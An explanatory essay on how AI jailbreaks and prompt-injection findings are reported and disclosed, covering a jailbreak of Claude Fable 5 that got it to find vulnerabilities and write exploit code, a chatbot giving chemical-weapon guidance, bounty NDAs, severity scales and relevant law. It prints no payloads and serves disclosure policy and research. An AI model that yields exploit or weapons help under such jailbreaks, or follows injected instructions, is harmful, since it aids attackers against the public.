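Asking the user to approve every command is less dependable. Users approve 93% of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited by Cyber Security News (2026). Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure does not prove that people were careless. But someone who has approved hundreds of ordinary commands may not notice a dangerous one, especially if the agent describes it as part of a security check. Milanov and Khlaaf raise this concern, as does the Frontier Model Forum.

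Customers of a hosted assistant may be unable to see which tools it uses or restrict what it can send. They can then only stop using the product or avoid giving it sensitive data, and they may never read a researcher's blog. The vendor has to make the change in these cases, so giving the vendor a short period of notice is particularly valuable.

The length of an embargo should depend on what the vendor can change and what users can do in the meantime. Rehberger's approach of reporting first and publishing after a fixed period suits most of these cases, although 120 days is too long when the vendor has already said it will not act.

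## Reporting jailbreaks when publication itself is dangerous

If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon, the people at risk may never have used the model, and a public warning doesn't help them protect themselves. Anyone who has the payload can use it to ask the same questions until the vendor blocks it, and the model's answers remain useful to an attacker afterward. A researcher therefore has a very strong reason to withhold both the payload and the answers. It is less obvious whom the researcher should tell, and what they should be free to say after the fix.

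### Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, an unpublished jailbreak took a major AI model off the market for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests or answers they flag as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

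The US government learned of Amazon's report and on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic complains that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner".

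CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) says that the Commerce Department issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic's account leaves this out, and it implies that the company had some warning. Neither CNAS nor Anthropic says when Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, or whether Amazon did so before the government found out. Without that date, nobody can judge whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

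Anthropic later reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If so, the results in Amazon's report added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had a stake in the outcome, because its product was off the market. The tests are also weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have obtained with the same technique.

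Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The fix took at most 18 days from the order, well within even the 30-day deadlines that Anthropic and Project Zero plan to adopt for software bugs. Anthropic might therefore have made the same fix under an ordinary embargo, without cutting off every user, although the suspension gave it an unusually strong reason to hurry.

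### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the problem was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. The rating depends on four scores:

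- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

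The first criterion is a version of marginal risk. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell before anyone else knew would have been serious. The same result today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner can find Log4Shell. By this reasoning, and given Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon finding would probably fall at or near the bottom of the scale. That rating may be right, but Anthropic was not a neutral party to draft the rules, because it had just lost three weeks of access to its product.

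For discoverability, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but it can make the same jailbreak look less urgent because the person who found it behaved responsibly. The low score is also accurate only until somebody else finds the technique, which may not take long. CNAS reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, within six hours of testing. Few attackers have that team's skill, but a vendor can't assume that it will take them months to find the same technique.

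CNAS proposes similar criteria and adds one for how long the jailbreak keeps working, from a single exchange to a long task that an agent carries out. It also proposes that two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models across the industry. Before the government decided to act, outside testing like this could have settled whether other models matched Fable 5's results.

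### Open terms for cyber, secrecy for biology

Anthropic also started a programme for outsiders to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) praises its terms, which are much more open than those for biological jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have found jailbreaks, so they would benefit from the freedom to publish that they recommend.

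The biological programmes are bounties for universal jailbreaks. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Programme | Who can take part | Reward | What participants may make public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | That the programme exists and that they take part |
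| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Under the GPT-5.5 terms, nothing about their prompts or findings |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak without the company's consent, "even resolved ones", and sets no end date for the restriction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* puts all prompts, model outputs, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's 2025 bounty for biological and chemical jailbreaks did the same. In July 2026, OpenAI made the GPT-5.5 bounty a continuing programme, doubled the main reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and kept the NDA requirement (OpenAI, 2026).

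Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these as programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms are narrower. Anthropic's 2026 rules require biological information, and OpenAI has also limited its current programme to biology. Someone who finds a jailbreak that yields instructions for a chemical weapon may have a serious result that neither bounty covers.

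Anthropic follows different rules for conventional bugs. Under its May 2026 security bounty policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities once they have coordinated the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. When Anthropic finds bugs in other vendors' software, it gives them a deadline. Participants in its biological bounty can't hold Anthropic to a deadline and have no general right to warn other vendors.

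Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast between cyber and biology to outside pressure on Anthropic to demonstrate a credible process after the Fable 5 suspension. That is plausible, but vendors also have a better reason for secrecy in biology. Developers can repair software when a jailbroken model reveals a vulnerability in it, but nobody can issue a patch that protects people from a pathogen.

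### How much does confidentiality need to cover?

Publishing a jailbreak before the vendor can block it could cause serious harm, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge. Confidentiality also protects the test itself. Anthropic gives participants harmful biological questions and a model to test, and it does not want them to reveal the questions or how its classifiers work. Some of this information would help an attacker even after the vendor had fixed a particular jailbreak.

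Neither company explains in its published terms why researchers should stay silent about the jailbreak itself after a fix. The best reason is probably that fixes are incomplete. A classifier trained to block one technique may miss a variation on it, and another company's model may have no defence against the technique. This is a good reason to keep the exact prompts secret for a long time.

If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, there is good reason to tell that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the NDAs do not clearly allow researchers to do this. The vendor that received the first report could pass on the warning, and the Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members to share such information. But a researcher who has signed an NDA cannot easily check whether the warning arrived, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how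 much they use the agreement.

They would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected vendors. A participant might then reveal that a universal jailbreak had worked on a named model and that the vendor took 40 days to block it. That disclosure would be roughly as detailed as the alerts Project Zero publishes about unfixed bugs. It could encourage attackers to look for another jailbreak, but only slightly, because Anthropic already says publicly that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

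An NDA that covers even this much information mainly protects the vendor's reputation. The vendor alone decides what the public learns, as happened with the three coding agents whose users received no advisory. It also decides how serious each finding is. Anthropic awards its bounties according to an internal rubric and at its "sole criteria and discretion", and the NDA prevents a participant who disagrees from showing the work to anyone else.

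Strict terms may even lead to more publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of signing an NDA, but they don't say how many people do this or how dangerous those jailbreaks are. An NDA doesn't bind people who refuse to sign it, and they may have the most useful reports.

### Vendors that do not accept reports

Most AI companies offer no such bounty, and many have no public way to report any security problem. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) sampled 264 distinct companies from nine lists of AI products that the research firm Gartner maintains for corporate buyers. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through search engines.

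They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that develop models, 8% lacked a channel and 48% mentioned AI vulnerabilities. By contrast, 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms had no channel, although outsiders often have less access to those products.

The policies most often accepted reports that resembled conventional security problems. Piao and colleagues give acceptance rates of 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. These cannot be shares of all 264 companies, because so few mentioned AI. The share of the whole sample that had said they would accept a jailbreak report was therefore lower than 27%.

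Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 1,130 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded by December 2024. Most involved harmful content, while vendors and academic researchers concentrated on technical attacks. Companies were thus least willing to accept reports of some of the problems people encountered most often.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have made the largest changes. Both now run their biological bounties continuously, and Anthropic has added the open cyber programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that these were the only two frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. This evidence doesn't cover policy changes at the hundreds of smaller vendors in the survey.

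Even where an address exists, a report may not get a substantive reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. An outsider who refuses Anthropic's NDA can still email the company about a jailbreak. Anthropic's security bounty promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but it excludes jailbreaks.

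Companies may have a legal reason not to answer jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning by legal scholars that developers might avoid documenting risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. The warning doesn't show that xAI or any other company ignored a report for that reason. Researchers have a legal worry too, because testing for harmful outputs can breach the vendor's usage policy.

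Google has given a different reason for excluding jailbreaks. It says fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it prefers people to report bad answers through the product. This is somewhat persuasive, because Meged's objection to paying for one bypass at a time applies to jailbreaks too. Google may also learn from ordinary users' reports which failures are common.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair to Fable 5 supports this, at least for a narrow jailbreak. They also tried Google's reporting tools. One let them mark an answer as unsafe but gave no acknowledgement, and another was a form for reporting unlawful content, with no guarantee of action. Neither let them describe a method that worked on many questions. Even if a repair takes years, Google could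 accept such a description now and restrict the most dangerous answers in the meantime.

### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive these reports. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, after an identity check. The organisation would rate it against a published standard, with outside specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, the researcher could publish a suitably restricted account and collect a bounty paid by the developers. The organisation would also publish figures for each model, including how many jailbreaks people had found and how long the developer took to fix them.

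*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already called for standard reports of all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes that protect researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure to pass reports to everyone affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave apply much the same plan to jailbreaks, where sending one report to several companies is especially useful because a technique can work on all their models.

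With a clearinghouse, the first vendor could no longer keep a finding from everyone else. But the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks, and perhaps the weapons information they produced, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It could reduce the danger by deleting the model's answers once specialists had assessed them and by sending each developer only what it needed to reproduce the problem.

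Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with because their developers can improve the next version but cannot add a safeguard to copies people already have. If a jailbreak also works on one of these models, no embargo will be long enough to make publishing the prompt safe. The organisation could still publish the date of the report, the jailbreak's severity and how each developer responded.

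In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other American universities took a first step towards this system by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as early-stage and dependent on developers' willingness to respond. They give no figures for the reports it has handled, so its release is not yet evidence that developers will act on those reports.

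CERT/CC is experienced and independent. If a jailbreak yields weapons instructions, CERT/CC could publish a notice at its 45-day deadline that names the model, the severity and the developer's response, and keep the prompt and answers secret. The developer would still have a deadline before the public learned how it had responded, and the notice would not show attackers how to repeat the jailbreak.

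## What a disclaimer and good faith are worth in law

Researchers who publish attacks often say they mean to teach or to help defenders, but courts and prosecutors do not have to believe them. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997), probably the best-known American case on the question, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit considered a manual for contract killers that its publisher had advertised "for academic study only!"

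### The murder manual

Paladin Press, a mail-order publisher, sold about 13,000 copies of *Hit Man*. James Perry ordered one in January 1992 and followed several of its instructions in March 1993 when he murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. Horn's former husband had hired him, expecting to inherit the boy's $2 million injury settlement, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hit Man Manual*. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

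The two sides agreed on certain facts, for one motion only, so that the judge could decide whether the First Amendment's protection of free speech was a complete defence. Paladin conceded that it had marketed the book to attract and assist criminals, that it intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also wanted to sell to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who only fantasised about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had not known about Perry's plan.

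The trial judge ruled for Paladin, relying on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a Supreme Court case about a Ku Klux Klan leader convicted under an Ohio law against advocating crime as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it (quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reports that the judge in *Rice* found the manual repugnant but saw no incitement in it. Perry had killed a year after buying it, and nothing in the text amounted to a command to kill immediately.

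### Abstract teaching and practical help

The Fourth Circuit reversed this decision. It held that *Brandenburg* protects advocacy, including "abstract teaching" that violence may be morally right or necessary, but that teaching the techniques of a crime is different. If a publisher gives such instruction in order to help criminals, the First Amendment does not automatically block a lawsuit, even if the crime happens much later.

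The court drew on earlier cases about ordinary crimes. In *United States v. Freeman*, a man who spoke at tax protest seminars could ask the jury to consider his free-speech rights where he had only criticised the tax laws as unfair, but not where he had helped people prepare false returns. In *United States v. Mendelsohn*, the defendants had distributed a computer program for recording and analysing bets, and another appeals court held that the program was too closely tied to illegal gambling to keep First Amendment protection. Of these cases, *Mendelsohn* is the closest to attack software, because the program itself did part of the work.

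Paladin's disclaimers did not help it. The Fourth Circuit thought that a few words on the cover and in the catalogue could not change how anyone would understand the book's detailed instructions, and that Paladin had added the disclaimers to titillate readers. The court also cited the catalogue entry containing the "academic study" line as evidence of intent, since a jury could take the line as sarcasm aimed at criminal buyers. A disclaimer can therefore count against the person who wrote it if readers are not meant to believe it.

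No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for trial, the publisher's insurer settled, and Paladin agreed to stop selling the book. Victims of an attempted contract murder later sued Paladin in Oregon. The federal court there let the case go ahead even though Paladin had not made the same concessions, because it thought the book's content and marketing were enough to show the publisher's intent. That case also settled.

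### Why *Rice* does not simply carry over to security research

Apart from Paladin's concessions, the Fourth Circuit listed four grounds on which a jury could infer that the publisher meant to help murderers: the book's declared purpose, its encouragement of murder, its marketing, and the lack of any believable lawful use. A typical paper on prompt injection differs on all four. For example, Szczepaniak and colleagues wrote for other researchers about dormant instructions and used their own attack generator to train better detectors.

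The judges also assumed that publishers would not be liable merely because they knew or could foresee that someone might misuse instructions for an activity that is sometimes lawful. Breaking into a computer, for example, is a security test if the owner has given permission. They regarded news reports of crimes as safe, however explicit. These assurances are useful to researchers, but they concern situations the court did not have to decide, and courts outside its five states do not have to follow even what it did decide.

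*Rice* is a greater threat to someone who publishes similar material for a different reason. Suppose a person sells working jailbreaks on a criminal forum, helps buyers use them against particular companies, and labels each one "for educational purposes only". The advertisements and messages to buyers would be much better evidence of intent than the disclaimer. A researcher who published the same text in a paper could be in a far stronger position, because the purpose, audience and surrounding explanation are different.

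Media companies warned in *Rice* that no music, video, book or newspaper article would be safe from lawsuits. The court answered that almost no publisher intends to assist a crime, but many free-speech groups criticised the decision afterwards. The court's reasoning should help a well-meaning publisher at trial, but an independent researcher might be unable to afford a lawyer long enough to prove good intentions.

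### Publishing before a fix

*Rice* is about publishing, and other laws apply to making or sharing attack tools and to testing an attack on someone else's system. A researcher who calls all three "educational" may overlook the difference. Countries also differ on when a researcher may publish at all. American law sets no general waiting period before disclosing vulnerabilities, so the deadlines of CERT/CC and Project Zero are voluntary.

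China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, are much stricter. Under Article 9, nobody may publish a vulnerability in a network product before the provider has made a fix available. A researcher who thinks earlier publication is necessary must assess the matter with the provider and report to two ministries, which decide whether to release the information. The article also forbids researchers to exaggerate the danger, to release programs made specifically to exploit vulnerabilities harmfully, or to give unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider.

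These rules leave a researcher in China little room to set a deadline like Project Zero's, because a vendor that never issues a fix can hold up publication unless the ministries intervene. They also appear to prevent the researcher from asking CERT/CC, an American organisation, for help with an unresponsive vendor. A teaching purpose does not lift any of these limits. For prompt injection, when the researcher could publish would depend largely on whether officials accepted a partial measure, such as a confirmation step, as the fix.

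### Making and sharing tools

Section 202c of Germany's criminal code makes it a crime to prepare certain computer offences, such as gaining unauthorised access to protected data, by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit them. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Security professionals objected because they use the same programs as attackers, and some filed complaints with the Federal Constitutional Court.

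The court dismissed their complaints in 2009, finding that section 202c did not threaten their work. A program with legitimate uses does not fall under the section merely because it would also be useful to a criminal. Its author must have written or altered it for a criminal purpose, and that purpose must be outwardly visible. Professionals who obtain real malware to test a client's defences also lack the required intent, because they are not preparing an offence.

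This reasoning should protect most of the testing software that AI researchers release, such as Alotaibi and Ahmed's tool for finding jailbreaks. Ransomware is a harder case. NYU's prototype was built around functions for stealing and encrypting files, so a prosecutor could more easily show what the program was for, and the researchers would have to rely more on their lack of criminal intent. Dated research plans and test records would be better evidence of that than a label, which may not stay with the file.

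Section 202c may not cover the simplest attacks on AI agents. It refers to passwords, other access codes and computer programs. A false hotel notice in plain English does not look like any of these, although an agent may follow its instructions much as a computer runs a program. A German court could still punish the person who sent the notice and obtained someone's private data, but for the theft, under a different section.

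### Testing on someone else's system

In May 2022, the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. To qualify, a researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the resulting information primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of product or its users.

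Because of this last requirement, what a researcher does with a finding can affect whether the test counts as good-faith research. The definition does not require researchers to tell the vendor first, so someone who publishes immediately to warn users may still qualify. But releasing a working payload without any advice for users would make it easier for a prosecutor to argue that security was not the main aim.

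The department warned that calling something research is not a "free pass", and gave the example of someone who looks for vulnerabilities to extort the owners. The person who released the altered version of Cline would probably also fail the good-faith test, whatever the motive, because the release was not designed to avoid harm.

Under the policy, breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge. The department gave the examples of embellishing a dating profile and using a pseudonym where the site forbids it. It wanted prosecutors to focus on defendants who had no permission to use a computer, or who knowingly entered a part of it that was closed to them, such as another user's email. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account seems closer to someone who embellishes a dating profile. Someone who sends a prompt injection to a stranger's assistant and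 receives the stranger's mail is much closer to the defendants the department wanted prosecutors to focus on.

Department of Justice prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing charges, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if that section advises against charging. The department also recommends that they consult a specialist in their own district at every important stage. These steps make a careless prosecution less likely.

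But the Justice Department's protection for good-faith security research is only a policy, and the department can replace it, as it replaced its 2014 policy. Legal experts cited by Krebs on Security warned that a defendant cannot use it as a defence in court. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* adds that it does not affect civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a company could still sue a researcher whom the government had decided not to charge. State prosecutors and foreign authorities do not have to follow it either.

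### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software or connected devices to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026. The reporting platform opened that day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), an independent guide to the law.

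Article 14 of the Act gives a manufacturer 24 hours from learning of the exploitation to send a first warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally shares a report with its counterparts in other countries, but the European Commission explains that the team may delay this on security grounds in exceptional cases. This short embargo among governments reduces the number of people who know about a flaw that has no fix yet.

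The Act does not require independent researchers to report, although they may do so voluntarily. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* lists only manufacturers and, at a later stage, the organisations that support open-source projects as having to report. A researcher's demonstration does not trigger the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline, because the Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the owner's permission.

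No attacks were known when Guan reported his findings on the three coding agents, so the new duties would not have required Anthropic, Google or GitHub to notify anyone. But a company in Cline's position, if its product fell under the Act, would have had a day to report the altered release and would have had to warn its users.

Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a law firm alert, suggests that the reporting duties may also increase pressure on companies to fix vulnerabilities and to tell customers and other governments about them. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and will normally have to publish information about a vulnerability once they release a security update for it.

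That rule could end some of the silence Guan objected to, at least for agents that count as products under the Act. It will help less with flaws that have no complete fix, because the duty to publish begins when the vendor releases a security update. A vendor that adds only a warning to its documentation, as Anthropic did, might argue that it had released no update and so had no duty to publish.

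### Safe harbours for people who test AI

A researcher who tests a commercial AI model usually needs an account, so the vendor can stop the work by closing it, without going to court. In March 2024, more than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and not to close their accounts (a technical safe harbour).

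In June 2024, three of the letter's organisers repeated the argument in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). They wrote that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. They pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers, but that people who study AI safety had no comparable support. The gap exists partly because the usual definitions of good-faith research cover only a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may leave out problems such as biased answers.

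Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exceptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one already covered good-faith security research. Supporters of AI red-teaming (attacking a system to test it) asked for another to cover research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

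The Office recommended against the exception in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed. The Office did not dispute the value of the research, but it found that the obstacles came mainly from vendors' terms and account bans, which an exception to section 1201 would not remove. It also found that much of the testing did not appear to involve bypassing an access control. That finding gives researchers some support for the view that writing an unusual prompt does not breach section 1201, though the decision left vendors free to enforce their contracts.

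Those contracts can rule out most jailbreak research. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, have forbidden users to bypass protective measures or safety mitigations. OpenAI also says it values the input of "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to its bug bounty rules. A researcher has to check that such an invitation covers the planned test.

Companies that offer protection often borrow the government's language. IBM's safe harbour policy (2025) repeats the Department of Justice's definition almost word for word, but adds IBM to the list of those researchers must design their tests to avoid harming ("individuals, the public, and IBM"). The addition could matter because a truthful report about a serious flaw may harm a company's reputation or sales. IBM could argue that this counts, although the clause covers how researchers carry out the test, not what they publish later.

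HackerOne (2026) announced the newest framework, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January 2026 as a shared standard for authorising tests of AI systems and protecting the people who run them. Its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the framework builds on the 2022 government policy and the company's earlier safe harbour for security research. The framework also covers AI safety research and other work on unintended behaviour, which addresses part of Klyman and colleagues' complaint.

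A framework like this protects researchers only when a company adopts it, and a company can authorise tests only on systems it controls. This is a serious limit for research on agents. If Google allowed someone to test Gemini, that permission would not cover a hotel's booking system that Gemini reached during the test, and the hotel could still complain. Researchers can reduce this risk by using their own accounts and invented data, as Nassi et al. and Szczepaniak et al. did. A safe harbour also does not release researchers from nondisclosure terms in a bounty contract.

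A company and a researcher may still disagree about what good faith means, and someone then has to decide. HackerOne excludes extortion in its standard terms for security research and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin. If the two sides disagree afterwards, they should look to common best practice. Best practice for conventional bugs includes well-known disclosure deadlines, but practice is less settled for AI.

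### Questions that courts have yet to settle

No reported decision seems to have tested whether a researcher is liable for publishing a prompt injection or jailbreak that somebody else then used. *Rice* offers a way to approach the question, but its facts were extreme, and the Fourth Circuit did not rule on the families' separate negligence claims against Paladin. A victim might bring a similar claim against a researcher, arguing that the researcher could easily have prevented the harm by withholding the payload until the vendor had a fix. The researcher could reply that the First Amendment protects truthful information even when misuse is foreseeable, which the judges in *Rice* thought likely but did not decide.

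It is also unclear whether a jailbreak can count as unauthorised access to a computer. The user has permission to send text to the model and receives only what the model produces, which suggests that it cannot. But a vendor could argue that its classifiers are a technical barrier and that a user who deliberately gets past them has entered a closed part of the system. The 2022 policy makes a federal prosecution on this theory unlikely when the user is a good-faith researcher. A vendor that has not offered a safe harbour could still make this argument in a civil suit.
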